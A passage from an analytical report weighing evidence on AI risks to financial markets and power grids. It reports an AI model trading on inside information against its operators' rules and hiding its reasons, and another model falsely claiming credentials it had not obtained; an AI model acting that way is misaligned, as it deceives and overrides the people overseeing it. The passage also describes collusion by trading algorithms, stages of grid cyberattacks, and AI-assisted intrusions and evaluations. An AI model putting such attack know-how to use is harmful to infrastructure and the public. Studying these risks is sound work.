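| Many information-insensitive investors, little noise | Apparent retaliation | Information-insensitive investors |
| Many information-insensitive investors, much noise | Learning errors | Mostly information-insensitive investors, partly noise traders |
| Few information-insensitive investors | Learning errors | Noise traders |

When there are few information-insensitive investors, the market maker sets the price mainly by guessing the asset's value from the orders. The programs then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know. The price mostly reflects noise, so neither program can use it to tell what the other has done.

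In both cases, the market gets worse for other investors. Liquidity falls, so their orders move the price more, and prices become less accurate. In the share example, the price stops at $106 instead of $108 when the true value is $112, so the error grows from $4 to $6. The damage shrinks as more programs compete. In tests with up to nine programs, the measure of excess profit was lower in the larger groups.

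### From holding back to inflating prices

Trading too cautiously makes a price less accurate, but people don't usually call it market manipulation. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for a European Central Bank (ECB) forum, describes a newer simulation that comes closer to manipulation. Its programs also plan ahead by predicting how the market will develop. When an asset's value rose, they bought together, pushed the price above the true value, and then sold.

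The agents made their money from momentum traders, who buy because a price is rising. The simulation included these traders by design, which makes the scheme easier than it might be among investors who can learn from their losses. Goldstein describes the research as work in progress.

Self-taught collusion and manipulation in financial markets have an evidence grade of "simulated" and an independence grade of "chooses the means to a given goal". People told the programs to maximise profit but never told them to collude. This goes further than Sarao's case because the programs found the method themselves, but it doesn't support the strong form of the market claim.

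### How well the simulation matches a real market

Goldstein argues that these results are credible for real markets because programs, unlike human volunteers, can't tell an experiment from the real thing. That is probably true of the programs, but the market in the experiment is artificial. Its rules stay the same for millions of periods, which doesn't happen in any real market.

Dou and colleagues compare each period to the life of an option about to expire. With one expiry per trading day, 20 million periods would take about 80,000 years. They accept that learning in a live market is impractical and say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. But any collusion learned there would have to continue in a real market with different rivals. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which collusion broke down at this step.

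The programs in the main experiments are also identical. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues write that using identical programs helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and the July version includes tests with different learning rates. They also argue that no firm would adopt a better program, because its rivals would do the same and everyone's profits would disappear. This is the least convincing part of their case, because trading firms spend heavily to get ahead of one another, and the first to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. Firms may still end up with similar software, for example by building on the same language model, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that their programs could then share errors.

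New competitors can also undermine collusion. If a third trader with the same information joined the share example while the first two bought 3 blocks each, the newcomer would profit most by also buying 3. Each trader would then make $9,000, the same as if all three were competing. But the newcomer would need the same private information, which may be expensive enough to protect a small group for some time.

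A better learning method might also prevent collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), one form of collusion disappeared when programs explored more carefully or estimated what their other options would have earned. But *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) found that more advanced programs, based on neural networks, consistently colluded in a simulated market modelled on airline ticket sales.

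Most of this research uses Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes there is no evidence that this method is especially common in pricing. Reinforcement learning does have some use in share trading. American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, but the program only adjusts how long an order waits, so it has little room to collude.

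The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that profit margins rose gradually over a couple of years after stations adopted it. The slow rise is consistent with software learning to avoid competition. But researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices changed. Petrol stations also face the same few neighbours every day, which makes collusion easier than on a busy exchange.

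### Studies of market makers

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) seems to reach the opposite result, judging by its subtitle, "Competition without Collusion". The researchers trained one market-making program, then trained three others separately against a fixed copy of it. A program that aimed only at its own profit learned to keep the gap between its buying and selling prices about 16 percent narrower than the first program's. Another, whose reward rose when its rival lost money, took much of the business and also narrowed the gap, which is good for customers.

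This is weak evidence against collusion because the experiment gave the programs little chance to collude. The fixed program could not learn to cooperate with its rivals or retaliate against them. The market price also moved at random regardless of what the programs did, so it gave no information about anyone's behaviour. In a different study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, market makers learned alongside one another, and Dou and colleagues describe the result as collusion.

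*The Invisible Handshake*, by Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, shows mathematically that collusion doesn't require complicated software. It analyses a repeated game between one market maker and one trader. Each adjusts its strategy in small steps, always in the direction that increases its own wealth. This process leads to prices above the competitive level, even when trades are small and the market is highly liquid. But the model has no third trader who could profit by selling at the inflated price, so it doesn't show how often collusion would survive in a crowded market.

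### Language models as traders

A language model can use what it has read about trading, so it doesn't need millions of practice rounds. It can also break a rule it has been told about. In 2023 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling company that pressed it to do better. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. When it received a tip about an unannounced merger, it bought the shares anyway in about three-quarters of runs, and it usually hid the real reason from its manager.

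This action was outside what the model's operators permitted. But the researchers had designed the scenario to encourage such behaviour, which became less common when they reduced the pressure. Apollo researchers reproduced the concealment in 2025 with a freely available model, Llama 3.3, while testing ways to detect deception. In a related experiment, researchers at the Bank of Italy asked a dozen models to play the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how often they did so. These results suggest that GPT-4 isn't the only model that breaks financial rules, but one model's record is a poor guide to how another will behave.

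Language models can also collude in simulated markets. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* surveys experiments in which pairs of models kept prices 15 to 25 percent above the competitive level without communicating. Collusion became less stable with three or four models and was hard to sustain with five or more. When researchers gave models a chat channel in simulated auctions, the models negotiated openly and formed cartels. Unlike tacit collusion, this leaves messages that an investigator could read.

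Ghaemi assumes that such models exist to maximise long-term reward, but a language model may follow its instructions even when another strategy would earn more. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's 2025 study, *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put models into a simulated share market and told them to act as different kinds of investor. The models kept to these roles whether or not doing so was profitable. Their trading still produced bubbles in some cases, so models that follow instructions can together distort a price.

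Language models have also traded real money. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. After about two and a half weeks, two had made money and four had lost it, with GPT-5 down about 60 percent. The contest showed that language models can place real trades on their own, but it provided little evidence of whether they would manipulate markets, because such small accounts can hardly move the price of bitcoin. It also provided little evidence of skill, because luck has a large effect over such a short time.

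### Rules that depend on intent

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned that trading programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It added that such programs could collude or manipulate a market without their managers intending it or knowing about it. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, while head of the SEC, said high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input, but they give no specific case.

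American competition law bans agreements that restrain trade, so investigators look for communication or signs of a shared plan. Programs that learn to trade less aggressively may leave no such evidence. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because collusion requires a secret agreement and the programs made none. He may be right about the word, but other investors lose the same amount of money whatever the practice is called.

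The intent requirement in the American ban on spoofing raises a similar problem. Suppose a program learns that placing and cancelling large orders makes money, and its owner has only told it to earn a profit. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the firm knew what the program was doing or deliberately ignored it. That is easier to prove after the first warning, because a firm that keeps running the program can no longer claim it didn't know.

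European Union rules on market abuse depend less on intent. An order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a false signal about supply, demand or price, so regulators can act against a firm that never meant to mislead anyone. Criminal penalties still generally require intent. The false-signal test suits self-taught spoofing fairly well, but it is less clear that it covers programs that trade too cautiously, because all their orders are genuine.

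Goldstein wants regulators to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are programs. But harmful results are hard to detect, because a cautious program may be colluding or just managing its risk. Limiting programs' memory might not help either, since Dou and colleagues warn that it could prevent retaliation but make learning errors worse. Before using a program, a firm could at least run it against copies of itself and check whether their profits stay above the competitive level.

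The best-known enforcement cases don't show how the law treats conduct that software learns on its own. Sarao's programs did what he wanted, and India's regulator accuses Jane Street of following a deliberate plan. In a 2015 American case, David Topkins admitted that he and other online poster sellers had agreed on prices before he wrote software to apply them. The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, centred on landlords sharing private data through the company.

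Self-taught collusion would also be hard to find in trading records. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. European firms have to label orders that come from an algorithm, but the label doesn't show whether a person wrote the strategy or the algorithm learned it.

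## What a power grid attack requires and what human attackers have achieved

Trading software can distort a price using only data, but cutting off electricity requires moving machinery that differs from site to site and has people looking after it. Attackers have cut power in Ukraine several times since 2015, and in December 2025 attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 Polish energy sites without causing a blackout. People planned and directed these attacks, which give an idea of what an AI system would have to match.

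### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. The balance shows up in the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators spin in step with it. If a power station fails, the remaining generators start to slow down because customers are drawing more energy than the generators receive, and the frequency begins to fall at this rate:

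fall per second = (power lost × normal frequency) ÷ (2 × H × capacity of the running generators)

H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the grid at full output. On a European grid with 100,000 megawatts of running generators and an H of 5 seconds, losing a 1,000-megawatt power station makes the frequency fall by 0.05 hertz per second. If nothing else changed, the frequency would reach 49 hertz after 20 seconds. At about that level, European grids start automatically cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Normally, other power stations raise their output long before then.

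High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it to customers. Substations connect the lines and change the voltage. Their breakers are switches that can interrupt a large current. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a report by the American industrial security company Dragos, explains that an open breaker stops the current and a closed one lets it flow, the opposite of what the words mean for firewalls. Protection relays measure the current and voltage and open a breaker when they detect a fault, before the equipment overheats. A remote terminal unit reports the substation's condition to a control room and passes on the operators' commands.

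Operators also keep enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one component. Suppose four lines each carry 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other three carry 80 each. If two fail, the remaining two would have to carry 120 each, so their relays disconnect them as well. *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (Ten, Yamashita and colleagues, 2018) describes how such overloads can spread from one substation to the next.

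This margin works better against accidents than against someone who chooses several targets at once. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Planners have to limit their checks to the combinations that seem most likely or most harmful, and an attacker may pick a different one.

### How operational technology differs from an office network

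Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. According to Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a typical grid controller has one job and communicates with a few other devices in a routine pattern, while a typical office computer runs many programs and contacts thousands of other machines. The controller's simple routine should, in theory, make an intruder easy to spot. But many controllers run on computer systems that are a generation old, were designed with little thought to security and can't be updated.

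Software updates also protect industrial control systems less than they protect office computers. *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, by Lee and Conway, cites Dragos's estimate that 64 percent of patches for these systems don't remove the risk, because the component was insecure by design. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring as an alternative, but patching has limits whether or not his figure is right. Control-room software is supposed to open breakers, so an intruder who gains an operator's access to it doesn't need to find a flaw in it.

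### The stages of an attack

Attackers usually start with the power company's office network. In Ukraine in 2015, they probably got in through emails with infected attachments, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). This takes ordinary criminal skills and anywhere from a day to months. It fails if nobody opens the attachment or if security software recognises it, although only 16 of 52 antivirus products detected the file in one of the earlier email campaigns. In Poland, the attackers got in through internet-facing security devices that required only a password, with no second proof of identity. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-incident team, companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may give access to several sites.

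Attackers next have to cross from the office network into OT. They need to find a connection between the two and steal the credentials of someone allowed to use it, which can take weeks. In 2015, the attackers in Ukraine used remote-access connections that the power companies had set up for their own staff. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American electricity-industry security centre E-ISAC and the training institute SANS, notes that these connections seem to have lacked a second login check that could have made the stolen passwords useless. Companies could also prevent the crossing by having no connection at all, but few are willing to give up remote access to hundreds of unstaffed sites.

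Once inside, the attackers have to learn the physical process, including which breaker feeds which area, how the operators' screens work and what each command will do. This takes electrical engineering as well as hacking skill, and usually months of work. The three Ukrainian companies used three different control systems, and the attackers learned all of them. E-ISAC and SANS rated this long reconnaissance as the attackers' strongest capability, ahead of their tools, and thought the attackers had almost certainly tested the attack on their own equipment. At a Polish heat and power plant, attackers couldn't reach some of the devices that control motors, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

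Causing the effect can then take only minutes. Anyone with an operator's access can open breakers, and in 2015 some operators watched attackers move the cursors on their screens to do so. Damaging the equipment permanently is harder, because the attacker also has to defeat the relays that protect it. Attackers can also disable a component that isn't needed to generate power. At the Polish wind and solar farms, they disabled remote terminal units, but the farms kept generating because those units pass on commands and the turbines can run without them.

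Some attackers also try to prevent recovery, which requires them to know how the company would repair the damage. In Ukraine, attackers disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, wiped computers, scheduled the backup power in some of the companies' buildings to switch off, and flooded a call centre with calls. The attempt mostly failed because engineers could drive to the substations. Good backups can also defeat such attempts, unless the attackers have reached them too.

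### What the attacks achieved

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Duration | Preparation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | About 225,000 | Up to 6 hours | 6 to 19 months | Staff operated substations by hand |
| Kyiv, 17 December 2016 | No published count | Just over an hour | No firm public figure | Staff switched to manual control |
| Ukraine, 10 October 2022 | No published count | Not published | About 4 months | Not published |
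| Poland, 29 December 2025 | None | No customer outage | 11 days to perhaps 9 months | Backups and resets at one plant |

The range for 2015 comes from two estimates. E-ISAC and SANS thought the attackers had been inside the networks for more than six months, while Idaho National Laboratory counted 575 days from an email campaign that probably first gave them access. The sources also disagree about the number of substations. E-ISAC and SANS give at least 27 across the three companies, but their summary lists 30 at just one, so the laboratory's figure of more than 50 is more believable. Even so, E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the attack reached only a small share of the country's consumers.

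The evidence grade for people causing a blackout through computers is "confirmed", because Ukrainian, American government and private investigators examined the 2015 attack. They found a lot of malicious software, but the attackers opened the breakers themselves, using the power companies' control systems.

A year later, the attackers had put this knowledge into a program, which Dragos calls CRASHOVERRIDE. According to Lee and Conway, it could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes. This fixed-rule automation sped up the last step, but the attackers still had to break in and learn the site.

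The 2016 attack also achieved less than the one before. It hit a single transmission substation and cut Kyiv's night-time electricity use by about a fifth. Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, thinks the attackers hoped for wider outages and physical damage, SecurityWeek reports. According to Dragos, the program included a part meant to disable protection relays, but it failed. If it had worked, staff hurrying to restore power could have reconnected lines that lacked their normal protection.

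Less is known about the attacks in 2022. In April, Ukraine and the security company ESET said they had stopped an attack on high-voltage substations by a new version of the same program. The security company Mandiant later reported that Russian military hackers had entered another Ukrainian power company's network by June and opened breakers on 10 October, the day of a mass missile attack on the country's infrastructure. Mandiant investigated the break-in, so its account is good evidence that the hackers caused an outage. But it didn't name the company or say how many people lost power, and the effect of the hacking is hard to separate from that of the missiles.

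The Polish attack came on December 29, during snowstorms and low temperatures. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators. At a large plant that heats nearly half a million homes and other customers, security software stopped a data-wiping program that had already started on more than 100 machines, then blocked a modified version the same day. CERT Polska found signs of intruders at this plant dating from March 2025, but couldn't establish that the same people were behind all the activity. The only apparent use of AI in the campaign was to write part of a wiping script used against a manufacturing company.

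The attackers did more physical harm at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system after 11 days in the plant's network, far less than the "many months, if not years" that Knake expected an attack on the American grid to take. But they already had access to a wind farm, and stopping one turbine is much simpler than coordinating dozens of substations. Staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, and nobody lost heat or electricity.

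The plant's owner first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time, and CERT Polska recognised the attack only because it knew about the others. Small incidents may therefore be missing from the public record. Investigators disagree about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence.

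### Access without a blackout

The United States says Volt Typhoon, a hacking group named by Microsoft, works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology (OT) in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

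Dragos has described one case in detail, at a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The intruders stayed for more than 300 days and took information about how the utility operated its equipment and how its grid was laid out. This information would help attackers with the third stage, learning the process.

No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon has caused a power cut. There is good evidence that it has had long-term access to networks, but the claim that it could use that access to cause a blackout rests on argument. The lack of an attack so far is only weak evidence that it can't, because a group preparing for a war has good reason to wait until the war starts.

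### Why the power came back quickly

Opening a breaker doesn't damage it, so closing it again restores power. In 2015 the attackers destroyed communication devices and computer data, but left the transformers and lines intact. Staff also knew how to run the system by hand, because they already did so after lightning strikes and equipment failures. Lee and Conway object to calling this a defensive success, since the companies went without automatic control for almost a year.

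Storms give power companies regular practice at restoring power. In 2016, the US Department of Energy received three reports of cyber incidents at utilities, none of which affected customers, according to Knake. That year, 41 weather events caused outages for 5.2 million customers.

Differences in equipment also limit how far an attack can spread. Dragos points out that two substations owned by the same company can be almost entirely different. The attackers in Poland, for example, seem to have automated part of the damage, working through the devices on each network in order, and when they failed at one, they didn't go on to the rest of that network. Operator computers with non-standard passwords also survived.

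Grids have spare capacity, so many local losses do not harm the wider system. CERT Polska reports that the Polish system would have stayed stable even if all 30 wind and solar farms had stopped generating. The 2015 attack was limited for a different reason, because the control centres it reached handled local distribution. Ten and colleagues describe regional and national centres above these that run the high-voltage lines.

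### How newer equipment could weaken these protections

Manual control works only if a company has enough workers and enough equipment they can operate by hand. Suppose a company has 25 crews, and each needs an hour to reach a substation and restore it. They could restore 50 substations in two hours, but 500 would take 20 hours. Knake reports that most experts thought American utilities would find it difficult to switch to manual control, and that some newer systems might not allow it at all. His figures go up to 2016, and companies may have improved or got worse since.

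Equipment is also becoming more uniform, because companies save money by buying the same products and training staff on one system. Lee and Conway cite PIPEDREAM, a set of attack tools that can work across several industries because so many sites use the same software. Investigators found it in 2022, before any known use of it to cause damage. PIPEDREAM supports the claim that attackers can reuse their work, but it doesn't show how many sites they could disrupt at once.

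Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their direct current into alternating current. Manufacturers often monitor and update these inverters over the internet. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses of supply. If home inverters deliver 5 kilowatts each, shutting off 600,000 of them would remove that much power. An attacker who took control of a manufacturer's update service might be able to reach that many without having to study each site.

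Most inverters also have no heavy spinning part to slow a fall in frequency. In the earlier example, if replacing conventional generators with inverters halved H to 2.5 seconds, the frequency would fall by 0.1 hertz per second and reach 49 hertz in 10 seconds instead of 20. Batteries can respond in a fraction of a second, so they can make up for much of this, but only while grid operators can rely on them. No attacker is known to have caused a blackout through inverters, so the claim that one could is "simulated" at best.

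The Polish attack is the best real-world evidence for the opposing case. The attackers got from the wind farm to the smaller heat plant through a private mobile-data network that the local grid operator used to communicate with equipment at both. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found in its surveys that this arrangement was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends blocking unneeded connections between devices, and says companies that can't check such a network's security should trust it no more than the open internet.

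## What AI has done against industrial and grid systems

Since late 2025, investigators have found AI agents and AI-written programs in real intrusions, and some of the intruders tried to reach industrial equipment. The public reports on these cases don't describe an AI system cutting off power or damaging a machine. Laboratory tests have gone further, but they leave out some of the hardest parts of an attack.

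### The water utility near Monterrey

The most detailed real case is the attack on a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. It was part of the Mexican hacking campaign in which the attacker set tasks for Claude Code and GPT-4.1. In February 2026 the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by AI, to describe what happened at the utility.

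The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which is software that passes data between office computers and equipment such as pumps. The attacker hadn't asked Claude to look for one and showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. Claude rated the gateway as an important target and noted that its login page asked only for a password. It put together a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the utility's operational technology (OT).

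The attack therefore failed to cross from the office network into OT. The AI mainly saved time. It identified the gateway within hours of getting into the network, and Dragos says people usually take considerably longer. But recognising a gateway is a small part of what the attackers in Ukraine spent months learning. An attacker who has found it still doesn't know which pump serves which district, or what switching it off would do.

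The attack failed more because of the utility's password than because of any limit in Claude's abilities. The list included factory-set passwords, so one of them might well have worked at a utility that had never changed its own. The gateway's web page lets users control equipment as well as monitor it, so a correct guess could have been serious even if the attacker didn't understand the plant.

The attacker breached the utility's office network but not its control system. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) called the case a "sophisticated takeover attempt". It was only an attempt, but "sophisticated" overstates the method, since Dragos found that the techniques were well known. Dragos's claim that the AI tools helped develop a "viable access pathway" to OT is also slightly too strong, because the only attempt it describes failed. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Cybersecurity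 Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The case supports the narrower claim that an attacker without this knowledge can now find industrial targets. It doesn't show what such an attacker could do after getting in.

Finding a route towards industrial equipment gets an evidence grade of "used". It isn't graded "confirmed" because Dragos joined Gambit's investigation and worked from the files Gambit had recovered, so its check wasn't fully independent. The independence grade is "chooses the means to a given goal", because a person had told Claude to explore the victim's network and Claude picked the gateway by itself.

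Dragos also writes that public discussion has sometimes amplified "fear and hype" about AI disrupting infrastructure on its own, and that it doesn't see this capability in real attacks. Dragos sells monitoring, so it would probably gain from a scarier story, which makes its caution more believable.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic had already reported an espionage campaign from September 2025, which Cybersecurity Dive mentions as a precedent. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. By the company's account, the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the attempts succeeded.

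The campaign aimed to steal information, so it is evidence about the early stages of an attack, when intruders enter a network and look around. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An attack on a substation leaves less room for such errors. A spy can check a password by trying it, but an attacker who is wrong about what a command does may find out only when the operators notice something odd.

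The evidence grade is "used" because the account comes from the company whose product the attackers misused. People chose the targets, so the independence grade is again "chooses the means to a given goal".

### The warning about Siemens controllers

A programmable logic controller is a small, sturdy computer that runs a machine by reading its sensors and switching its parts on and off. On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were searching the internet for exposed controllers from this widely used family and using AI to write programs that could read and change the data on them. They disguised the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. Energy was one of the six sectors they targeted most.

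The agencies believe the attackers were studying sites and refining their tools to disrupt equipment later. They list changes to controller data among the observed activity, which means these attackers went further than the one in Monterrey, but the agencies report no disruption. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

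AI's role here was smaller than in Mexico. People used it to write code, which counts as "assists" on the independence scale. According to TechCentral.ie, Siemens said the warning contained no new vulnerabilities, so the AI was turning public information into working programs. The agencies say this dramatically reduces the skill and time an attacker needs, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Their warning supports a grade of "used" for AI-written tools against industrial controllers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

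The agencies call the scripts an "evolution" in attackers' capabilities, while Dragos says that current models offer nothing new against industrial systems. Both can be right if the methods are old but few people had the skill to use them, because a tool that supplies the skill leads to more attacks of the same kind. If the exposed controllers had been protected mostly by a shortage of capable attackers, their owners have lost much of that protection and should take the controllers off the internet, as the agencies recommend.

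Some coverage blamed a country for the attacks, although the agencies' warning names none. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* begins by saying that the agencies had warned of Iranian hackers, but says further down that they didn't specify where the attacks came from. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, correctly describes the attackers as unidentified.

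### The British generator

The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran took a small British power plant offline for four days in July 2026. The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but has not attributed it to anyone, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (The National, 2026) names CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as the suspects.

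Nobody lost power. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny", according to Envirotec's *Iran linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). The Financial Times described it as a peaker plant, which supplies power for short periods when demand is high. Many such plants run only a few hours a week. At five hours a week, a plant that was offline for four days would lose about three hours of generation.

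There is no public evidence that AI had a role in the attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, said nothing had been released about how it happened. The attackers may have used AI to write some of their code, as many programmers do, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Until investigators publish the method, the case belongs with the other attacks by people. It shows that hackers can stop a small generator, but it shouldn't count as evidence about what AI can do.

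### AISI's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The other, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and includes industrial systems. In both, the AI agent starts with access to the network.

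AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It was the first model to finish the office range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-network part of that range, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

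By May, AISI had received a newer version of the same model. That version finished the office range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the office range in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the office range, the newer one would still beat the older by at least this much in nearly one in five such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because finishing an attack even once shows that a model can do every step.

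The steps also have to succeed in sequence, so a small gain in reliability makes a large difference to the final result. If a model passes each of the 32 steps with the same probability *p*, its chance of finishing is

chance of finishing = *p*^32

With 90 percent reliability per step, the model finishes the test about 3 percent of the time. It finishes 30 percent of the time with 96.3 percent reliability and 60 percent of the time with 98.4 percent. A model can therefore look almost harmless on a long test and then complete it regularly after a modest improvement in reliability. These figures aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, because real steps differ in difficulty and the model can retry many of them.

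AISI's figures may also understate what the models can do. On the ranges, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (fragments of text), and the models were still making progress near that limit. Its separate set of shorter hacking tasks has become too easy. The longest would take an expert up to 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. In February, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

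More capable models have followed. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. In the framework's 2025 version, that level covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. The rating is a serious warning, partly because a company has little commercial reason to label its own product this way. But it is OpenAI's own judgement about computer systems in general, and it doesn't show that Astra can operate a substation or get around the relays that protect one.

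AISI's results support a grade of "tested" for an AI agent taking over a small, undefended office network once it has access. The grade for carrying such an attack through to industrial systems is "simulated", because Cooling Tower has no real physical equipment. In both cases, AISI set the goal and the model chose how to pursue it.

### Sending commands to substation devices

An agent that reaches a substation's network still has to communicate with the equipment there. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested AI models on this skill with 81 tasks about digital substations, where protection relays and other devices communicate over a network. In 30 tasks, the models answered questions about files that describe how a substation is set up. In another 30, they examined recorded network traffic. The remaining 21 were live tasks, in which they had to read or change something on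 an emulated device, such as opening a breaker or altering the current at which a relay trips. The device's recorded state showed whether they had succeeded.

The researchers ran the tests with and without special tools, which were ready-made functions that a model could call to read or write a value and get back a clear answer. Without them, the model had to produce commands for a general-purpose computer and get the details of the industrial protocols right. The table shows how often each model succeeded on the live tasks.

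| Model | Without special tools | With special tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

On the live tasks, GPT-5.1 and the other models often got the form of the command wrong. For example, they tried to change read-only values or lost track when a device returned an unfamiliar code. Special tools fixed most of these problems. Lack of knowledge evidently wasn't GPT-5.1's main problem, since it scored 95.7 percent on the questions about substation files without any special tools.

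A test without good tools can therefore badly underestimate an attacker who has them. Qwen3.5 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 nano without the tools and far better with them, so a ranking of models made without the tools wouldn't hold with them. People have to build the tools, but only once, and then any number of agents can use them. A capable model might also write its own. In Monterrey, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for working through office networks and kept improving it during the attack, though nothing comparable is on record for substations.

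Qwen3.5 also matters because it is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Anthropic can close the account of someone who misuses Claude, but nobody can do that to a person running a downloaded model.

OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so GPT-5.1's score of 60.1 percent without special tools is best read as a minimum for current models. The score with tools is already close to the maximum, so measuring further progress would require harder tasks.

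The tasks are also small. GPT-5.1 typically finished one in 25 seconds for about three cents. For the live tasks, it started with the device's address and permission to connect. These tasks resemble the last step of the 2016 attack on Kyiv, which the attackers automated without a language model. The evidence grade for an AI agent sending working commands to substation devices is "simulated", because the devices were software imitations. Keppler and colleagues note that such imitations can't replace research on manufacturers' own equipment.

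### Planning attacks on several plants

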